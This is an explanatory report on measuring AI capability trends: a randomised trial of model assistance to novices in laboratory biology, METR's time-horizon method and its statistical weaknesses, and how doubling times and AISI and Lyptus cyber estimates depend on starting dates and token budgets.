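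A randomised trial can separate the effect of the model from the effect of determination. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

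The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models gave no detectable advantage on this measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With only nine successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

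Other results from the trial favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it carries less weight than the preregistered result.

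Comparing the trial with AISI's protocol study suggests that the large advantage models gave people in writing protocols mostly did not carry over to laboratory work. If the models had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 participants would have completed the core tasks. Only four did, and a success rate of 19 in 77 lies outside the trial's confidence interval. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people, tasks and possibly models.

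Hong and colleagues' records suggest some reasons:

- The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. AISI had found a similar weakness, since the models it tested struggled to design complete plasmids (small circles of DNA).
- Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas test questions come ready-made from experts.
- Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture, so they got no benefit from the skill that AISI measured with its photographs.
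- Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn manual techniques by watching them.

The trial also casts doubt on AISI's observation about heavier use. In cell culture, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Supporters of AISI's approach can reply that the trial used models from mid-2025 and that developers have released several generations since. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and people now have more practice. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, by providing the laboratory and materials and simplifying the DNA assembly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the work and was consulted on the design,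 though it had no authority over it.

AISI's tests are better for tracking the pace of change because AISI can repeat them on every new model within days or weeks, while a laboratory trial with 153 people takes months. The trial is better evidence of what novices could actually do in the summer of 2025, but a single trial can't show how fast the help models give novices is growing. Measuring that would require repeating the trial with newer models and the same tasks, preferably with more participants or for longer than eight weeks.

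The problem extends beyond biology. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quoted the safety report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

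The gap would barely distort a trend if it stayed constant, but there is no reason to expect that. It could shrink as models get better at guiding beginners, and real-world risk would then rise faster than the scores. It could also widen if developers trained their models to do well on such tests.

### Updates since the first edition

AISI had not published a second edition of the report by late November 2026. The list of posts on its website included none on 25 November. The site still directed visitors to the December 2025 report on 30 November, when AISI posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

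In the meantime, AISI has published new results one subject at a time, most often on cybersecurity. Its October 2026 posts on biology covered other questions, such as whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description. The 2025 report's charts are still the latest in the series for the comparisons with PhD holders and the self-replication tests, and they include no model released after October 2025.

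## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike most of the scores in AISI's trends report, the time horizon has no ceiling.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 110 minutes for its much later model o3. An ordinary test could hardly compare the two, because GPT-2 would fail any task that challenged o3.

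### Choosing and timing the tasks

The original task suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They came from three collections: 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the shortest ones to measure early models, since GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

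| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster |

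To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid contractors to do them. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing sooner than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

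METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person and better predicts the models' results. When METR had no successful attempt, a researcher estimated the time. For the eight-hour research problems, METR fixed the time first and set the pass mark at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

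In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

### Running the models and fitting the curve

METR first tests a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures. It then runs the model several times on every task. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports six. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In the 2025 paper, METR allowed enough tokens for scores to plateau, whereas AISI caps tokens for its cyber trend. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

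Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- *p* is the chance that the model completes a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes skilled people.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- *β* (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
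- *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.
- log₂ counts doublings, so going from one minute to two is the same step as going from four hours to eight.

When a task is as long as the horizon (*t* = *h*), the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. METR knows *t* for each task and how often the model succeeded, and it finds the values of *h* and *β* that make those results most likely. Some tasks are near-copies of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* similar ones a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

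The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. In METR (2026), an analysis of how modelling choices affect the results, the formula for a success rate *q* is equivalent to:

horizon at q = h / 2^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 80%, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.386.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore:

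β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.4

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model's chance of success is 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, 60% on tasks half that long, and 40% on tasks twice that long. Because the decline is so gradual, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks. The table compares the curve for Opus 4.5 with that of a hypothetical model with the same 50% horizon and twice the slope.

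| Task length | Opus 4.5 (slope 0.4) | Imaginary model (slope 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.9% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 86% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% |

The imaginary model's 80% horizon would be 1 hour 27 minutes, over three times that of Opus 4.5. A minister who saw only the 50% figures would think the two models equally capable.

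The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was unusually wide for Opus 4.5. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes this gap. If models had a half-life, meaning an equal chance of failing in each minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter. A wider gap suggests that something besides length makes tasks hard for models, so they fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

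Part of the gap came from a penalty on steep slopes that METR mistakenly included in its calculation until March 2026, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also make the curve shallower, because a logistic curve allows for hardly any. METR tested this by altering the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the altered results were strictly better.

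METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve for Opus 4.6. Among the reasonable ones, 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons by a factor of two. Giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard method, which fits a separate slope for each.

### The interval around the estimate

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR estimates how different by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then fits a new curve to the result. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

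The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), said they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On the larger suite, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 moved much further, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to chance.

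As with AISI's scores, comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than any single figure. But the intervals don't account for error in the human times.

### What the number does not mean

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. In the 2025 paper, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay for the same work. Repeating a short task does not lengthen a model's horizon, since METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

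The horizon does not measure the share of jobs a model can do. A model with an eight-hour horizon could not necessarily do a day's work in any office, because most jobs involve other people, knowledge of the organisation, and results that no program can check. Doubling the horizon would not necessarily double the amount of work a company can automate, either. People might have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

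Finally, a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An employer who ran the model again after a failure would therefore often get another failure.

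### Is half the time good enough?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that a 50% success threshold is a poor guide to reliability. METR accepts much of this. A METR author wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that people should not assume they can delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.5 would reach 98% only on tasks of about 22 seconds, but this figure is just an illustration because the curve fits poorly for very short tasks.

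METR can't simply measure the 99% horizon instead. It would need about 300 very varied tasks in each band of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon is a partial substitute, and in the 2025 paper it grew at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. But both come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check. Improvement on very hard tasks can also flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

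The right success rate depends on what a government wants to know. Marcus's objection is decisive for a tax office that wants to automate its casework, where even 80% is too low. But a hacker who can see immediately whether an attack has worked may accept a model that fails half the time.

### How good are the human times?

METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the larger suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It had measured a larger share, six of 14, in the original suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. Cotra (2026), who herself works at METR, gave this reliance on estimates as one reason for not taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

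To gauge the error in its task lengths, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where it had both. It concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A four-hour task could easily be listed as taking one hour or 16. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated, which would make the best models' 50% horizons too long. METR's rough correction would shorten these horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR capped task lengths at eight hours as a simpler check, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

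Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR times tasks using only the contractors' successful attempts, and on long tasks they often failed more than half the time. If slower people were more likely to give up, the recorded times are too short, and so are the models' horizons. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the contractors by the same method, they got about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task. They think this is artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks.

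The choice of people to time matters even more. METR gave the same handful of real problems from its own software to the staff who maintained it and to outside contractors. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The sample was tiny, but METR now tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the software well might need seven to 24 minutes, if the same ratios applied.

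Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a METR task takes people is a good predictor of how difficult it is for models overall, but that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. One reason for the weak relationship on short tasks may be that people spend much of their time getting started. In recordings of tasks lasting five to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

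A more basic criticism is that the horizon adds little to an ordinary score. *How to game the METR plot* used only each model's overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope, and recovered much the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian's work partly supports this criticism. They estimated a general ability score for each model and found that, after rescaling, the scores almost matched METR's horizons. This match supports METR's comparisons between models more than its claim that the units are hours of human work.

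### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. None requires working with colleagues, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks a "messiness" score out of 16, with a point for each feature such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

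Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. This is good evidence that moderate messiness lowers the horizon without changing how fast it grows. It can't show what happens on work as messy as a research paper, because the suite contained none.

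Results from outside METR's task suite fit its findings less well. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs and found no correlation between a job's fee, which should roughly reflect the hours needed, and the models' success. METR's author still had no explanation for this. In November 2026 the technology writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark does, and that the gap is growing. Such data cover real work, which METR's tasks only imitate, but they are harder to compare over time because employees choose what to give a model and may hand over harder work as it improves.

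METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

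### Other fields

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing tests in other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would manage screen-based tasks of one to three minutes. METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception. Horizons in software and screen-based tasks were growing at similar rates.

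In some fields the measure may not work. Models could correctly answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but METR found that the time a human needs was a poor predictor of which questions they would get right. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found a similarly weak link between human time and model success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. If longer tasks are not harder for models, the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, and a small change in the success rate changes the horizon greatly.

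Computer security suits the method better. Besides the UK AI Security Institute, the research firm Lyptus Research has applied it to cyber tasks, with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The two estimates for Opus 4.6 used different tasks, experts and token budgets, so the difference between them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

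## Turning measurements into a rate of change

METR uses the horizons of successive models to calculate a doubling time, the time it takes for the horizon of the best models to double.

### Fitting the line

When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, a chart of it against time curves upwards ever more steeply. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each value straightens the curve, because every doubling then adds exactly one. A horizon of four minutes has a logarithm of 2, eight minutes 3, and 16 minutes 4. The calculation has three steps:

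1. Plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Evaluators usually include only models that set a record when they came out, so that the line follows the frontier.
2. Find the straight line closest to the points, by making the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible.
3. Divide one by the slope of the line. If the logarithm rises by 0.005 a day, the horizon doubles every 200 days.

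| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 5.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719* | 9.5 |

The asterisk marks a value calculated after METR corrected an error in March 2026. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the other recent values in the table are probably somewhat too high.

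A line fitted to the first six models gives a doubling time of 137 days. METR used 11 record-setting models and got 131 days. Joining GPT-4 directly to Opus 4.5 would give 151 days, because GPT-4 was above the fitted line when it came out. A fit to many models depends less on the first and last ones.

The straight line assumes exponential growth. METR also tried linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date. Both fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much worse. METR did not use an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The exponential fit therefore gives no information about when growth might end.

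Nguyen and Fithian criticised other parts of METR's method but did not dispute the exponential growth. They pointed out that METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates horizons, so the method itself does not create the exponential pattern.

### The starting date

METR's January 2026 data give three different doubling times, depending on where the line starts:

- since 2019: 196 days
- since 2023: 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161)
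- since 2024: 89 days, for which METR gave no interval.

The 2023 and 2024 figures differ largely because of one slow period. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's larger suite, only half a doubling above GPT-4, which was 14 months older. Horizons then doubled six times in the 18 months to Opus 4.5. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period, so it shows faster growth than one that starts in 2023.

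Growth looks faster with each later start date in the three figures, but a line that starts later still, through only the table's four 2025 models, has a doubling time of about 120 days. Four models are too few for a firm estimate, but the 89-day figure looks fast partly because its line starts at a low point.

Another reason for caution is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that METR's tasks hardly get harder for models as task length increases from two to 30 minutes. The best models passed through this range between early 2024 and early 2025, so some of the fastest doublings on record may have required the least improvement in the models.

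A trend's starting date is easier to defend if there is a reason for it besides the data. The UK AI Security Institute starts its cyber trend in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If an analyst tries several dates and picks the one that gives the steepest line, the result will exaggerate the pace.

Press reports can omit the starting date. Newsroom America wrote that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's figure for the whole period was about seven months.

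### Extrapolating to a target

To estimate when models will reach a given horizon, multiply the doubling time *d* by the number of doublings still to come:

time to target = *d* × log₂(target / present value)

Suppose a minister asks when models will be able to complete a month's work, about 167 hours, with a 50% success rate. That target is 31 times as long as Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 4.97 doublings away.

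| Line starts in | Doubling time | Time to target | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 980 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |

The same data give dates 17 months apart, so a law that took effect at the end of 2027 would be early on one reading and almost a year late on another.

Uncertainty about the present value also affects the projected date. With a 131-day doubling time, the target would be 770 days away at the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 (170 minutes) and 495 days away at the upper end (729 minutes). The interval around the doubling time gives a similar range, from about 530 to 800 days. The doubling time matters more for more distant targets, because the effect of an error in it grows with every doubling, whereas an error in the present value shifts the date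 by the same amount for any target.

None of these ranges allows for a change in the trend. The target is also far beyond anything METR had measured, since the suite it used for these horizons had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

### When the rate changes but the models do not

METR's move to a larger task suite shortened its estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. With earlier models lower and later ones higher, the trend line became steeper. METR attributed the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. It had also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the old and new trend lines are based on slightly different sets of models.

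The correction of 3 March 2026 had the opposite effect. It removed the mistaken penalty on steep success curves. The penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated growth. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it delays an extrapolated date by about six weeks.

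The doubling times hardly changed. A chart by the writer Poleg, with data to April 2026, lists METR's fitted values as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The data included newer models by then, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the correction.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results, allowing for uncertainty in those times and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

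ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones. Newer models would then have longer horizons than METR reported, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

### The British cyber estimates

The UK AI Security Institute described the fall in its estimated cyber doubling time, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, as an acceleration. That conclusion is safe only if the two estimates used the same method.

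The institute did not state in its post which models or token budget it used for the November estimate. The February estimate covers models since late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The success rate is not the problem, because the November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80% success, and the February estimate used 80%.

Either difference could have a large effect on the trend. A larger token budget alone made the institute's recent cyber trend about 60% steeper. An effect of that size would shorten an eight-month doubling time to five months with the same models.

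The Lyptus Research study of 291 cyber tasks shows how the starting date affects the estimated rate of change. The Decoder reported that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024.

| Estimate | Success rate | Models since | Tokens per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | Not stated | 8 months |
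| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Late 2024 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, long period | 50% | 2019 | 2 million | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, recent period | 50% | 2024 | 2 million | 5.7 months |

The longer Lyptus figure is 1.7 times the shorter one, and the institute's November figure is also 1.7 times its February one. Lyptus used the same results for both figures and changed only the starting date. If the institute also moved its starting date, its two estimates may be evidence that progress sped up in 2024, and only weak evidence about the three months between them.

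The evidence for the faster pace itself is better. Using METR's results, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, also at 80% success and since late 2024. Its own estimate of 4.7 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 come from different tasks and experts. All three estimates are well below eight months, though they cover largely the same models.

The Lyptus study also shows why a doubling time needs a stated token budget. Raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress.

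Two models then exceeded both trends. The institute had estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Over the next seven months, that horizon would have grown to about half an hour at the November rate or about 45 minutes at the February rate. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Both had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger token budget can't explain the result.

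### A faster trend or one unusual model

The institute said it was unclear whether these two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of faster growth. Only results from later models can settle this.

Suppose the horizon has been doubling every 4.7 months, and a new model has four times the horizon that the trend line predicts. On the day of release, three explanations would look the same. If the model is an outlier, perhaps because it happens to suit the test, later models will fall back towards the line. If it marks a one-off jump, the best model a year later will still be at about four times the old line. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, the best model by then will be at about 11 times the old line.

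Evaluators can check whether a trend depends on any one model by removing each model in turn and refitting the line. When the institute did this for its February estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. One unusual model is therefore unlikely to have created the trend, but the next model may not follow it.

Adding a single model has a similarly small effect. Including Mythos Preview in the METR results changed the institute's calculated doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. This makes a long trend less prone to false alarms, but the fitted rate will also be slow to reflect a real acceleration. A government that wants early warning should therefore track how far each new model is from the trend line as well as the doubling time.

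A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a chart of Anthropic's internal capability scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line fitted well. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, a return to normal growth would look like an acceleration.

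An apparent jump can also depend on a handful of tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 solved every time.

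Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. METR thought the high scores were legitimate because the model is generally good at problems of this kind. But strength in one type of problem is weaker evidence of a faster general trend than improvement across the suite would be.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Horizons grew faster than METR's first trend implied. In March 2025, METR reported that they were doubling about every seven months, a rate that would produce a 2.4-fold rise in nine months. They then rose about sixfold in nine months, according to one of the method's main developers, writing for METR. That is equivalent to doubling every three and a half months.

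The January 2026 fits soon faced a test of their own. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5, they would have predicted the following horizons for that date:

- 6.9 hours from the line since 2019
- 7.9 hours from the line since 2023
- 9.4 hours from the line since 2024.

METR estimated 12 hours, above all three predictions. Without the public tasks, the estimate was 7.2 hours, between the two lowest predictions. Because individual estimates are this uncertain, one model a few weeks later is a poor test of the trend.

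Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, charted the length of tasks that models could complete if AI coding advanced very fast. Naam read the chart as predicting that models would complete tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. He compared it with an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, less than a quarter of a working month. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's capability scores, so it may also be wrong.

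Naam estimated the 80% horizon for real research tasks inside AI companies. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

The figures that OpenAI has published support him at one success rate and METR at another. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

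| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's success curve converts these figures into rough horizons, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

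The two rates differ because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the success curve. The 80% result is less certain because it assumes the curve for tasks of two to eight hours also holds for tasks of about 15 minutes, but it is close to Naam's figure for October. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so a government that relied on that pattern could expect dependable automation of research much too soon.

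## Recognising when a test can no longer show the pace

A fitted doubling time depends heavily on the newest models, which are also the hardest to measure. In 2026 some of them became too capable for the task suites used by METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators could still calculate a figure for each model, but it increasingly depended on a handful of tasks, on how they scored cheating, or on the token budget.

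### Too few hard tasks

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer. METR considers any reading above 16 hours on this suite unreliable, so the figure is a lower bound and doesn't show how much longer the model's time horizon might be.

A suite can measure a model only if it contains some tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs easy tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't, so that the model's ability lies between them. The table assumes that a suite has five 16-hour tasks and that a model tries each once. It uses METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6, which is typical of the models in METR's 2025 paper.

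| True 50% horizon | Success rate on a 16-hour task | Chance of solving exactly four of five | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 23% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 64 hours | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| 256 hours | 92% | 29% | 65% |

If the model solves four of the five, its horizon is very unlikely to be as short as four hours. But horizons of 64 and 256 hours, which are two doublings apart, fit the result almost equally well. If it solves all five, the longest horizon in the table fits best, and an even longer one would fit better. Running the same five tasks again would add little, because models tend to either always pass or always fail a given task.

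The first warning is therefore an interval whose upper end is far above the estimate. On METR's larger suite, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, Lee gives an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of five to 66 hours, so the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

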